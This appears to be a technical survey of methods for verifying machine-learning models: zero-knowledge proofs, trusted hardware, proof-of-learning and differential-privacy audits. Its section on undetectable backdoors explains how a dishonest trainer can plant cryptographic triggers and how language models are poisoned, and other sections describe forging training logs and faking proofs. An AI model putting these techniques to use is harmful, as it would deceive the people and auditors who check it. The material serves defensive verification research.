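### Proofs that keep the weights secret

Anyone who runs CROWN needs the weights, which many companies treat as trade secrets. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) combines CROWN with zero-knowledge proofs in a system called PANDA. The model's owner commits to the weights, runs CROWN in private, and proves that the arithmetic was right. The proof only has to show that the chosen lines are valid, not how the owner found them. For a ReLU, the upper line must meet the curve at both ends of the range, and the lower line must pass through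 the origin with a slope of 0 or 1. For smooth S-shaped activation functions, checking four points is enough.

The largest ReLU network tested had 2.9 million parameters and recognised handwritten digits. The only earlier system found for comparison handled networks of about 100 parameters. On one processor core, a proof for the larger network took 226 seconds to produce and 9.6 seconds to check, while CROWN alone took 0.44 seconds. Each proof covers only one image and one size of change to it.

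Zhong and colleagues timed versions of the protocols that do not hide the weights, and they estimate that hiding them would slow the prover by a small constant factor. Their proofs apply to a version of the model with rounded numbers. They have only experimental evidence that the results carry over to the original model, although in their tests PANDA confirmed every claim that CROWN confirmed.

Rounding matters for any model that engineers quantise before release. Under aviation's software standard, as Urban and Miné describe it, a proof about a program's source code does not count for the compiled program unless the compilation is certified too. By the same standard, a proof about the model on the developer's server does not cover the quantised copy on a customer's phone, so the developer should verify the file that users get.

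Large language models far exceed these figures. VaultGemma, which is small for a language model, has about 350 times as many parameters as PANDA's largest network. CROWN's running time grows with the cube of the layers' width and the square of their number, so layers ten times as wide take about a thousand times as long. Language models also use attention, which multiplies computed values by each other. Lines drawn around a curve of one variable do not cover such products. For text, Zhong and colleagues used networks with a single hidden layer of 128 neurons, taken from a 2025 verification competition. These networks sort medical queries into high and low risk, or tell human writing from a robot's.

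Verification tools that do not hide the weights can handle larger networks than PANDA, as CROWN's time of under half a second suggests. Their limit is hard to state as a number of parameters, because a wider box leaves more ReLUs undecided, so the same network can be easy to verify for one claim and infeasible for another. Soltanalian (2026) notes in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* that the competitions show continuing progress but also large differences in difficulty between benchmarks.

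### Why exact verification is hard

An exact verifier would always finish with either a proof or a counterexample. For ReLU networks, deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it, but a method that quickly found one for every network that has one could also be used to solve every other problem in NP quickly, which would prove that P = NP. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) shows that this hardness holds even for networks with one layer. Because inputs are real numbers, which can have endless digits, proving NP-completeness also requires showing that whenever counterexamples exist, at least one is short enough to write down. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) added this missing step. Proving that no counterexample exists is the complementary problem, and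 *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that it is correspondingly hard for networks with one hidden layer and a single output.

Soltanalian shows why exact verification is hard by encoding the logic puzzle 3-SAT as a ReLU network. In 3-SAT, the solver gets a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C" and has to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. Soltanalian turns each condition into four ReLUs, which together add 1/3 to the network's output if the condition holds and nothing if it fails. For m conditions, the output can reach m/3 only if the puzzle has a solution. Allowing inputs between 0 and 1 doesn't change this, because rounding them to 0 or 1 never lowers the output. An exact verifier that could determine whether the output stays below m/3 would therefore solve the puzzle.

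Soltanalian proved that adding a little random noise to the weights does not make such contrived networks easy to verify. Even with noise on every weight, no exact verifier runs in polynomial time on average for every starting network, unless randomised algorithms can solve all of NP efficiently. The theorem is about the worst starting network, and the networks that people train may well be easier to verify.

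Researchers had also proved more precise lower limits on the running time, but some of these depended on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT takes exponential time. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is linear within each one, so the obvious exact method is to check every region. A network with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons can have about 500,000 regions with two inputs and about 2.7 × 10^23 with ten. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, showed that checking every region is essentially the best possible method if the hypothesis is true.

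In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) with an algorithm for 3-SAT. According to Aaronson (2026), its running time grows roughly like exp(n/√log n) for n variables, which is a little slower than exponential growth. The theorem that no method can do much better than checking every region assumed the hypothesis, so it no longer applies, but nobody has found a better method as a result. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the new algorithm is an exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. The NP-completeness results never depended on the hypothesis, and whether P equals NP is still open.

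### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Verification can be NP-complete and still be easy for most real models, but a dishonest developer can choose a model that is hard to verify. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires an outside company to train its loan classifier. The company plants a backdoor and sells applicants a "profile-cleaning" service, which changes a few digits of the requested amount so that the model approves the loan.

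Their first theorem applies to every training method. The company adds a routine that treats part of each application as a digital signature on the rest and overrides the classifier when the signature is valid. If secure signatures exist, nobody without the secret key can feasibly find an input on which the altered model differs from the original, so testing will not expose the backdoor. Someone who reads the weights might still notice the signature checker.

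A second theorem covers buyers who can read the weights. It has four premises:

- The training method is Random Fourier Features. The network has one hidden layer whose weights are random numbers that training never changes, and only the output layer learns.
- The company follows this method exactly, on the data that the client prescribed, but secretly chooses the "random" numbers.
- The detector sees all the weights and the training data, but has only a realistic (polynomial) amount of computing time.
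- Certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve.

Under these premises, no detector can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. Yet anyone who holds the key can flip the classifier's output on any input by changing that input slightly.

This limits what CROWN or any other fast, sound method can do for such networks. A sound method never certifies a backdoored model against changes large enough to include the trigger. If it often certified honest models against changes of that size, it could be used to tell them apart from backdoored ones, which would contradict the theorem. It must therefore also reject nearly all honest models for changes of that size.

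The second theorem does not cover today's language models, whose developers train all the layers. Goldwasser and colleagues present it as a proof of concept. They show how to make the signature backdoor survive further training but leave open whether this one would. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) extended undetectability to a restricted class of deep networks and to detectors with unlimited computing power, although their backdoor makes very different inputs produce nearly the same output. They also point out that in the 2022 construction, an attacker without the key can efficiently find manipulations at least as strong as those the key provides. The same attack would have to work on honestly trained models too, because otherwise it would reveal the backdoor. The key therefore gives an attacker less additional power than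 the loan example suggests.

An outsider who can only poison the data can do less than a dishonest trainer. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who influence training only through the labels of poisoned examples. If the model can learn the trigger rule from those examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attack fails. In experiments on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, the backdoor worked when the secret rule was easy to learn, but the defender also recovered the rule. When the rule was cryptographically hard, neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance. However, the defender needs examples of the trigger, which may not be available until someone has used the backdoor.

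### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares how a defender might remove an undetectable backdoor to how people wash their hands without first looking for germs.

Suppose that the correct answer to every input x is 3x, and that an attacker has corrupted the model's answers around x = 2. To find the answer at 2, the defender queries the model on two random inputs, say 5 and 8. The model returns 15 and 24, and the line through those points gives 6 at x = 2. The defender repeats this with other random inputs and takes the median of the results. An attacker who wants the model to pass an accuracy test can corrupt only a small share of inputs, so most of the random queries return correct answers. Randomised smoothing does not give this protection, because it queries the model only on inputs near the original one,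 and the attacker may have corrupted all of them.

The method needs no assumption about how the attacker built the backdoor. The defender can measure the model's accuracy on fresh samples, but must also know how the inputs are distributed and that the correct answers nearly follow a simple rule, such as a straight line or a polynomial. Errors can also grow a lot. With 100 input features, the basic theorem for linear rules guarantees answers within 20 of the truth only if the model is within 0.01 of the truth on most inputs. An error of 20 might be acceptable for predicting a quantity in the millions, but not for a probability. The method can't yet be used for chatbots, because the correct reply to a customer's question follows no known simple rule.

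The bank could instead demand a proof that the company trained the model as agreed. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers, because the company tampers only with those in the second theorem.

### Rotation, colour and meaning

Suppose that a verifier has proved that a network gives a picture of a stop sign the same label when each pixel value changes by up to 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The proof remains correct but does not cover the picture taken when the sun comes out and brightens every pixel by 0.1, or one with a colour shift of that size. It also does not cover a camera tilt of a few degrees, which can turn pixels at the edges of the letters from white to red and change their green and blue values by almost 1. Allowing changes of up to 1 would not help, because the proof would then have to cover every possible image, and only a network that gives them all the same label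 could pass.

A developer can prove robustness to some of these changes separately. Brightening depends on a single number, so a verifier can compute limits over a range of brightness levels, and Delseny and colleagues cite a method that does this. Rotation also depends on one number, the angle, although it changes each pixel in a more complicated way. But separate proofs for rotation and brightening do not cover a picture that is both rotated and brightened.

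Nobody has a formula for all the pictures that a driver would recognise as a stop sign, including signs partly covered by snow, stickers or a branch. Delseny and colleagues say that the similarity of two images cannot be reduced to a distance between their pixels, and they list finding an acceptable measure as an open challenge. Text has the same problem. "The patient can breathe" and "The patient can't breathe" differ by two characters but need opposite responses, while "He is gasping for air" needs the same response as the second sentence but shares almost no words with it. A proof that typing errors never change a medical model's answer would cover neither case. If it did count the missing "'t" as a typing error, it would prove that the model gets one of the first two sentences wrong.

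Robustness does not imply accuracy either. A network that labels every picture "stop sign" would pass all the robustness checks above. A buyer therefore also needs to know how often the model is right, and usually has to estimate that from a sample of labelled pictures.

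## Verifying how a model was trained and run

A file of weights does not reveal how the model was trained, and a customer who uses a model over the internet does not even see the weights. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, list ways a provider could exploit this. It could answer with a smaller or more heavily quantised model than the one it advertises, skip part of the data a customer paid it to train on, or leave out the privacy steps it promised.

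There are three main ways to check a computation that ran on someone else's machine. The provider can attach a cryptographic proof, a checker can run the computation again, or protected hardware can sign a statement of what it ran.

### How a proof of a computation works

A zero-knowledge proof lets the provider keep its weights and data secret. PANDA used one to prove that a network is robust, and similar tools can cover a language model's answer or a step of training. The work has four parts:

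1. The prover writes the computation as equations over whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime. Weights such as 0.37 have to be scaled up and rounded first.
2. The prover commits to the weights, the data and the intermediate values, so that it can't change them later.
3. A method called sumcheck proves the matrix multiplications.
4. Lookups in a table prove the functions that are awkward to write as multiplications and additions.

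Sumcheck lets a verifier check a long sum without adding up its terms. This suits neural networks because every entry in a matrix product is such a sum. Suppose a row of one matrix is (3, 5), a column of the other is (2, 4), and the prover claims that 3 × 2 + 5 × 4 = 26. The line a(x) = 3 + 2x gives the row's entries at x = 0 and x = 1, and b(x) = 2 + 2x gives the column's. The prover sends the product of the two lines, g(x) = 4x² + 10x + 6, and the verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 6 + 20 = 26. The verifier then picks a random number, say 7. The prover uses the commitments to show that a(7) = 17 and b(7) = 16, and the verifier checks that 17 × 16 equals g(7), which is 272.

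A prover who claimed 27 would have to send a different quadratic. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so the verifier would miss the false claim only if it happened to pick one of those points. In real systems, the verifier picks from about 2^254 numbers.

Each round of sumcheck halves the number of terms in the sum, so a sum of 4,096 terms takes 12 rounds. The verifier checks one random combination of all the entries in the product rather than each entry separately. Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices takes about 69 billion multiplications, but the verifier can check the result with 12 short rounds of sumcheck, plus the checks on the commitments.

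For a function such as the exponential, the prover and verifier agree on a table of all permitted pairs of input and output. The prover then shows that every pair it used is in the table. A random number α from the verifier merges each pair (x, y) into a single number, x + αy. Let s1, s2 and so on be the merged pairs that the prover used, let t1, t2 and so on be those in the table, and let mj be the number of times the prover used entry j. For a second random number β, the prover shows that

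Σ 1/(β + si) = Σ mj/(β + tj).

A pair that is missing from the table adds a term on the left that nothing on the right can match, so the two sides differ for almost every β. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used tables of 65,536 entries. The inputs to softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities, had too wide a range for one table, so *zkLoRA* split each input into five pieces and looked them up separately.

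### What proofs cost

Checking a proof usually takes seconds or less, but producing one is slow. Xia and colleagues cite a proving time of 803 seconds for one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens, or about 0.4 seconds per token.

Training takes more computation to prove. zkLoRA covers low-rank fine-tuning, which freezes the original weights and trains a pair of small added matrices. For models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving one step took 122 to 249 seconds, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At 200 seconds each, proving 1,000 steps would take 2.3 days. Each step in these tests used only one training example, so proving a single pass over 20,000 Wikipedia articles, as many as in the private fine-tuning experiment described earlier, would take about 46 days. Several GPUs could prove different steps at the same time, which would shorten the wait without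 reducing the total computation.

These totals exclude the commitments, which took Liao and colleagues another 156 to 554 seconds. A prover can reuse commitments to frozen weights but needs new ones for values that change at every step. Xia and colleagues also measured ratios higher than a thousand when they reran the system. For a seven-billion-parameter model, the proof took 5,000 times as long as the step itself with 64 tokens of text and 11,000 times as long with 2,048.

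Proofs are slow partly because AI chips are built for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while many proof systems calculate with 256-bit ones. The prover also has to account for every intermediate value. For one fine-tuning step of a seven-billion-parameter model, these values total about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory, so the prover has to handle the layers one at a time to fit them on one 80-gigabyte chip. Xia and colleagues found that no single operation accounts for most of the computation in every system, so a chip that speeds up one operation may just make another the bottleneck.

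The computation needed to prove answers is falling quickly, however. The company Attestable reports proofs for a 31-billion-parameter model at 53 tokens per second on one GPU, about 20 times as fast per token as the 803-second result. Xia and colleagues warn that such figures come from different hardware, number formats and security levels, so the factor of 20 is only a rough guide. If it is roughly right, the amount of computation will soon be a weak objection to proving a model's answers, though it remains a strong objection to proving a whole training run.

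### What the verifier still has to trust

The verifier of a zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematical assumptions instead of having to trust the provider or a chip maker. zkLoRA's commitments are binding only if a certain problem on elliptic curves is hard to solve. Someone who could solve it could commit to one set of weights and later open the commitment to another. The announcement of 5 December 2026 about weaknesses in widely used cryptography makes this assumption look less safe.

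Commitments built from hash functions avoid elliptic curves. Xia and colleagues tested them on one block of a language model. Switching to hash-based commitments made the proof about seven times as large but cut proving time by a third and verification time by about 60%. The two versions also used different number systems, which may explain some of the difference. Xia and colleagues found no hash-based prover that could handle a whole large language model.

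The verifier also relies on the program that checks the proof. Xia and colleagues tested a refactored version of the public code for zkLLM, the system behind the 803-second figure. They found that they could change the weights and the proof would still pass, because the code did not tie the values of the weights to the claim. The bug was in the code, not the method, but a customer who relied on that code would have had no guarantee about which model had answered.

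Rounding causes a smaller problem, as it did for PANDA. In *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out that existing systems certify a rounded computation and do not directly limit how far it is from the exact answer. They designed a protocol in which the prover and verifier may both round at every step, and the verifier still rejects, with high probability, any output too far from the exact one. The permitted errors have to be set by working backwards from the input layer, because a dishonest prover could otherwise shrink a large error a little in each round until it passed. The protocol is a theoretical result so far.

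### Proofs of private training

Developers who promise differential privacy have a motive to cheat, because clipping and noise make the model worse. According to *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a developer can cheat by skipping the clipping, reducing the noise, reusing the same noise, or protecting only some of the steps. The paper also cites a report that one component of Apple's privacy system uploaded data with the protection switched off.

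*Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) proves that a training program can pass any black-box audit and still have no differential privacy at all. The program behaves normally until a secret trigger appears, then outputs its training data instead of a model.

A system called Confidential-DPproof uses zero-knowledge proofs instead. According to *PAC to the Future* (2026), it lets an auditor confirm, without seeing the data or the model, that the developer trained with DP-SGD at the promised level of privacy.

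Such a proof has to cover the noise as well as the arithmetic. A developer who picks the "random" numbers could choose values close to zero. In published statistics, an official could shift a count in a preferred direction and attribute the change to noise. *Verifiable Differential Privacy* (2022) therefore requires a proof that the noise was drawn honestly. Commonly, the developer commits to a secret random string, the auditor then sends a second one, and the developer generates the noise from the two combined. Neither side can control the result, and the auditor does not learn the noise, so it cannot subtract it.

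The 2022 paper also proves that no scheme of this kind can be secure against adversaries with unlimited computing power. A publicly checkable proof of differential privacy therefore relies on some mathematical problem being hard to solve, an assumption that differential privacy alone does not need.

Proofs of private training are still far too slow for language models. Confidential-DPproof took about 100 hours for a model with 41,000 parameters, and the auditor had to stay online throughout. VeriDP, a newer system, takes 0.34 to 8.5 seconds of one processor core per training example, for networks of up to 11.2 million parameters. VaultGemma's training processed about 52 billion sequences. At 8.5 seconds each, a proof would take about 14,000 core-years, before allowing for VaultGemma being about 90 times larger than VeriDP's largest network.

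For simpler models, checking can take less computation than training. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* gives a private training method for convex problems, in which the error has a single valley. Logistic regression, a standard way to predict yes-or-no outcomes, is one such problem. With n records and d weights, the verifier needs only n gradients and d × ⌈log₂ n⌉ random numbers. For a million records, that is a million gradients and 20 random numbers per weight. Deep networks are not convex, so the result does not cover them.

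### Certifying the result instead of the training

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, avoid the cost of proving training by certifying how the finished model performs on text that an auditor chooses:

1. The auditor sets a measure, such as prediction error, and a range of acceptable scores.
2. The developer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor then reveals the test text.
4. The developer runs the model on it and proves that the committed weights produced the score.

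The developer cannot tune the model to the test, because the commitment comes before the test. The auditor can also use the method to compare the model's errors on text about two groups of people, or to check whether the model predicts a particular document suspiciously well, which is a sign that it memorised the document.

The resources required depend on the length of the test text, not the length of training. The table compares zkLLMPoT with systems that prove the training itself.

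| System | What it proves | Parameters | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential-DPproof | A private training run | 41,000 | 100 hours |
| ZKAudit | One training step | 3.5 million | 328 seconds |
| Kaizen | One training step | 10.1 million | 882 seconds |
| zkLoRA | One fine-tuning step | 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | The score on 512 tokens | 1.1 to 1.5 billion | 41 to 59 seconds |
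| zkLLMPoT | The score on 512 tokens | 13 billion | 131 seconds |

Liang and colleagues calculated their proof times by timing each type of operation separately on synthetic numbers and adding up the results, so a complete proof may take longer. Committing to the weights of the smaller models takes another 138 to 206 seconds, but this is done only once per model.

A zkLLMPoT certificate proves much less than a proof of training, because a developer could train on stolen medical records without privacy noise and still get a good score. The auditor also has to choose text that the developer could not foresee. If the text came from a well-known benchmark, the model might have learned the answers before the developer committed to the weights. The score on the chosen text is proved, but it is only a statistical estimate of how the model does on other text.

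Even so, this seems the most practical of the three kinds of proof for large models today. Many buyers care more about a model's behavior than about how its developer trained it, and a test that the developer cannot prepare for is useful evidence of that behavior.

### Running the computation again

A verifier with the same data, code and hardware can repeat the computation. In 2021 Jia and colleagues proposed a version of this for training, called proof-of-learning. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals, records which data each step used, and signs that data. The verifier loads one saved checkpoint, repeats the steps up to the next one, and measures how far the result is from the saved weights. To reduce the work, the verifier repeats only the intervals in which the weights changed most, on the theory that a forged log is more likely to contain large changes.

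The developer could use such a log to show that it did the training it was paid for, or that it owns a model someone else has copied. The method needs no elaborate cryptography, but the verifier sees the weights and the training data, so the developer has to trust the verifier with them.

A thief can exploit the verifier's tolerance for small differences, which is needed because repeating the same training on GPUs rarely gives identical weights. Suppose the verifier accepts a distance of up to 0.1, and the stolen weights are a distance of 10 from some random starting point. The thief saves 200 checkpoints along the straight line between the two, each 0.05 from the last, and supplies training examples that barely change the model. When the verifier repeats an interval, the model stays almost where it was, which is within 0.1 of the next checkpoint, so the log passes even though the thief did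 no training.

Zhang and colleagues published an attack of this type. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) found in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that the attack worked only with loose settings, such as a 10% tolerance over 100 steps, which the verifier can tighten. But the team, which included the protocol's inventors, then found attacks that needed less computation and worked across different settings. One weakness was that the verifier checks the steps with the largest changes. A forger who knows this can include a few honest steps with big changes for the verifier to check, and fake the rest.

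Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody could prove proof-of-learning robust without a better theory of how deep networks learn. They gave two reasons:

- Nobody had a precise model of how hardware noise builds up during training, so a verifier could not work out the smallest tolerance that would still accept every honest run.
- Nobody knew whether someone who already has the final weights can construct a valid log for less than the cost of training. The team found no practical attack that exploited this, but could not rule one out.

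One suggestion is that developers commit to the data and the log as training proceeds. This would stop a thief from backdating a log but would not remove the problem of the tolerance.

### Getting the same answer twice

Much of the noise comes from rounding. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000, so adding 1 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while subtracting first gives 1. GPUs add up thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary between chips and sometimes between runs on the same chip.

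*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to deal with small differences between the results that different chips produce. Verde, a system for settling disputes about machine-learning computations, comes with a software library that performs additions in a fixed order, so that different chips produce identical results. One training method computes with extra digits and rounds after each stage, which removes most of the differences. When a value lies so close to a rounding boundary that another chip might round it the other way, the developer records which way it was rounded so that the verifier can do the same.

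If honest runs match exactly, the verifier can set the tolerance to zero, and the straight-line forgery fails. Exact results also make it easy to locate a disagreement. Suppose two parties disagree about a computation of a million steps. They compare hashes of their results at the halfway point. If the hashes match, the first difference is in the second half; otherwise, it is in the first. Repeating this about 20 times isolates a single step, and a referee reruns only that step. This works as long as at least one party is honest, but someone still has to repeat the entire computation to discover a disagreement, which doubles the computation needed for a large training run.

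Fixing the order of operations can slow GPUs down. Another system, TAO, lets them run normally and allows a measured margin of error for each type of operation. This is more convenient for a provider with many kinds of chip, but someone cheating can try to hide small changes inside the margin. Ge and colleagues consider such margins open to attack in their own system, so they keep a running total of the differences to prevent many small ones from adding up unnoticed.

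### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) lets a remote verifier check a computation without repeating it. The check has three stages:

1. **Measurement.** When the program starts, the hardware computes a hash of its code.
2. **Signing.** The hardware signs that hash with a secret key inside the chip. It also signs a random number that the verifier has just sent, which prevents the operator from reusing an old attestation.
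3. **Remote checking.** The verifier uses the manufacturer's certificate to confirm that the key belongs to a genuine chip, and compares the hash with that of a program it has inspected.

This method is much faster than a zero-knowledge proof, but the verifier has to trust the chip's manufacturer, the chip's physical security and the inspected program.

The main practical difficulty is that large models need GPUs, and many GPUs have no TEE. According to Ge and colleagues, Nvidia's A100 and earlier chips have none. The newer H100 and H200 do, but all data entering or leaving passes through an encrypted buffer, which slows training substantially. Ge and colleagues consider only the latest generation, such as the B200, fully supported. Training language models privately, entirely in a CPU's TEE, was eight to nine times slower.

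One solution combines an ordinary processor's trusted execution environment (TEE) with unprotected GPUs. The GPUs compute and clip the gradients, while the TEE adds the noise, updates the weights, and checks a random sample of the GPUs' work by recomputing it. In tests on language models, this took 4.4% to 14.9% longer than normal private training.

Random checks catch frequent cheating much better than rare cheating. If the TEE checked 5% of the steps, a developer who cheated on 200 of them would go undetected with a probability of 0.95^200, or about 0.004%, but one who cheated on ten would go undetected about 60% of the time. Ge and colleagues tried three attacks in which the GPUs return forged gradients that steer the protected model towards one trained without privacy. With fewer than 50 forged steps, at most 1% of training, the attacks improved the model little or not at all and caused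 no measurable extra leakage. Because the experiments tested only three attacks, the certificate does not prove the stated ε against a developer who cheats rarely and in some other way.

Physical attacks have also broken TEEs. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that uses less than $1,000 of equipment to observe the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys from servers with Intel and AMD TEEs, including, in some cases, the keys that sign attestations. With such a key, an attacker can produce a valid attestation for a program that never ran in a TEE. Intel and AMD replied that physical attacks were outside the threat models of these products.

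That reply is reasonable for a customer who rents a server in a well-guarded data centre and worries mainly about hackers. It is much less reassuring when a regulator wants to check a company that owns its servers, because the company can open them at any time. A guarantee based on a TEE should therefore state who has physical access to the machine.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose sealing AI chips in an enclosure that detects tampering and wipes the signing keys. They want it to withstand tampering even by governments, but expect early versions to fall short.

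TEEs can also make re-execution more private. Xia and colleagues describe a fine-tuning system that commits to the values passing between blocks of a model and later reruns randomly chosen blocks inside trusted hardware. The system slowed training by 11% to 36%. For a 14-billion-parameter model, it stored 179 to 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples, so storage could become expensive in long training runs.

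### What a valid proof leaves open

These methods check only that a declared process ran on particular data, so Szyller's "garbage in, attested garbage out" applies to all of them. If a developer unknowingly commits to a dataset with 250 poisoned documents and trains on it as agreed, the proof will be valid even though the model may have a backdoor.

A proof about a model's answers does not establish that the model is good. Gong and Liu (2026) showed in *Hollow-LLM Attack* that a provider can declare a large model, fill it with weights that do only the work of a small one, and still produce valid proofs. For a published model, a customer can ask for proof that the committed weights are the published ones. For a secret model, the customer would need separate evidence of quality, such as a zkLLMPoT score.

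Random choices are easier to overlook. The accounting for DP-SGD assumes that each record has the same small chance of entering each batch. If that chance is supposed to be 1% but the developer puts one patient's record into every batch, the record can influence the model about a hundred times as often. The published ε would then be too low for that patient, even if the developer clipped every gradient and added all the noise correctly. The undetectable backdoor in the bank's loan classifier also relied on tampered random numbers.

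*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) includes the choice of batches in the proof. Anyone can replay the public version of the procedure, while the private version hides which records each batch contained. Private training needs this secrecy because the usual privacy accounting assumes that an attacker does not know which batches included a given record.

Even when the random numbers used in training are generated honestly, a developer can retrain until a model passes a test. Suppose only one training run in 100 produces a model that passes a safety test, by luck. A developer who trains 300 times with different random numbers has a 95% chance of at least one pass and can publish a valid proof of that run alone. To prevent this, the auditor can supply part of the random numbers after the developer has committed to the data and code, and require the developer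 to report every run it starts.

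## Auditability: letting an outsider check the guarantee

Proofs of training are still too slow for most models. An outsider who wants to know whether a developer kept a promise therefore usually has to work with other evidence, such as attacks, test results and logs. A guarantee is auditable if it passes four tests:

- The auditor is independent of the developer.
- The auditor has enough access to check the claim.
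- The evidence matches the exact system in use.
- The auditor can detect evidence that is out of date or that someone has altered.

A company's evaluation of its own model is not an independent audit. An outside laboratory that can only send prompts to a chatbot can count how often the chatbot reveals phone numbers, but it can't work out the privacy parameter ε. Even a thorough report on the model a company served in March is no evidence about the one it serves in April unless someone can show that the two model files have the same hash.

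### A correct proof and faulty code

A privacy guarantee with a correct proof can still fail if the code doesn't implement the algorithm in the proof. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) exposed such a failure in Backpropagation Clipping, a variant of DP-SGD. Its public code trained a model to recognise handwritten digits. The inventors reported 98.9% accuracy at ε = 0.21 and δ = 10^-5, which would have been a large improvement on existing methods.

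The auditors used the code to train 100,000 models on the standard set of 60,000 digits, and another 100,000 on the same set plus one deliberately mislabelled image. They guessed that a model had trained on the extra image whenever its loss on that image was below 2.64. This flagged 4,922 of the models that had trained on it and 174 of those that had not. If ε had been 0.21, an attack with 174 false positives could have had at most about 216 true positives. The auditors concluded that ε was above 2.79, with less than one chance in ten billion of being wrong.

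The software averages the training error over a batch of 4,096 images, which divides each image's gradient by 4,096 before clipping. The code mistakenly divided by 4,096 again when it calculated how much noise to add, so the noise was 4,096 times too small. The inventors acknowledged the mistake and began adding the missing noise, which makes the model significantly less accurate.

Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier programs with very similar bugs. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) reports more bugs in major open-source privacy libraries. Its method inspects a program's internal values during a run instead of analysing thousands of outputs, so the audit is about as fast as an ordinary software test. But the auditor needs the source code, which a company may not want to share.

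### Turning an attack into a number

An auditor can rearrange the limit on membership attacks, TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ, so that the measured rates of any one attack give a lower bound:

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).

For the digit classifier, the measured rates of 4.922% and 0.174% give an ε of 3.34, but some of that could be luck. An attack that flagged one member and no outsiders would have a false positive rate of zero, so the formula would give an infinite ε from a single correct guess. Auditors therefore use the lowest plausible TPR and the highest plausible FPR, here 4.491% and 0.274%, which give 2.79. Tramèr and colleagues also chose the image and the threshold using separate models, which they then discarded, because choosing them on the final models would have favoured lucky results.

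Training about 1,000 models, which takes roughly eight hours on one GPU, would have been enough to refute the claimed 0.21 with 99% confidence. That is practical for a digit classifier, but not for a large language model. In 2023 Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski showed how to audit with a single training run. The auditor creates many artificial records, called canaries, and adds a random selection of them to the training data, so that each canary serves as a separate small experiment.

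*Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) seems to report the tightest one-run results so far. At each training step, the auditor measures how far the noisy gradient points in each canary's direction, and adds up these measurements over the whole run. The totals for the canaries left out form a bell curve around zero, and the totals for those included form a second curve further to the right. In the reported settings, with 2,500 steps that each sample about 8% of the records, the curves are about 1.6 standard deviations apart. One canary's total is weak evidence, but with 5,000 canaries the auditor can estimate where both curves lie, and a formula converts their positions and widths into ε. Older methods reduced each total to a yes-or-no guess, which discarded information.

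The team trained an image classifier at a proved ε of 8 and measured 6.7, with 95% confidence. They then planted three errors, modelled on real ones, in the training code. A developer who missed such an error would still have claimed ε = 8, so an audit catches it only if the measured value is above 8. The table also includes the 2023 method and a 2025 refinement by Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri.

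| Training code | Actual ε | 2023 method | 2025 method | 2026 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.0 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| Noise set for half the real clipping threshold | 22.0 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 15.8 |
| Twice as many steps, same noise | 12.1 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Twice the declared sampling rate | 18.9 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 16.2 |

The 2026 method catches all three errors, the 2025 method catches two and the 2023 method none.

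For these audits, the auditor has to insert the canaries before training, control their gradients and see the noisy gradient at every step. A regulator might be able to insist on this access, but a customer who receives a finished model can't. The result also applies only to the audited training run, so it doesn't establish anything for certain about a released model that the developer trained separately.

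### When the attack fails

According to the table, the 2023 method measured an ε of 5.5 for a program whose actual ε was 22. A developer could have published that figure to support its claimed ε of 8. A weak attack always gives a low number, so a failed attack puts no upper limit on ε. Only a proof can set that limit, and the limit holds only if the code follows the proof.

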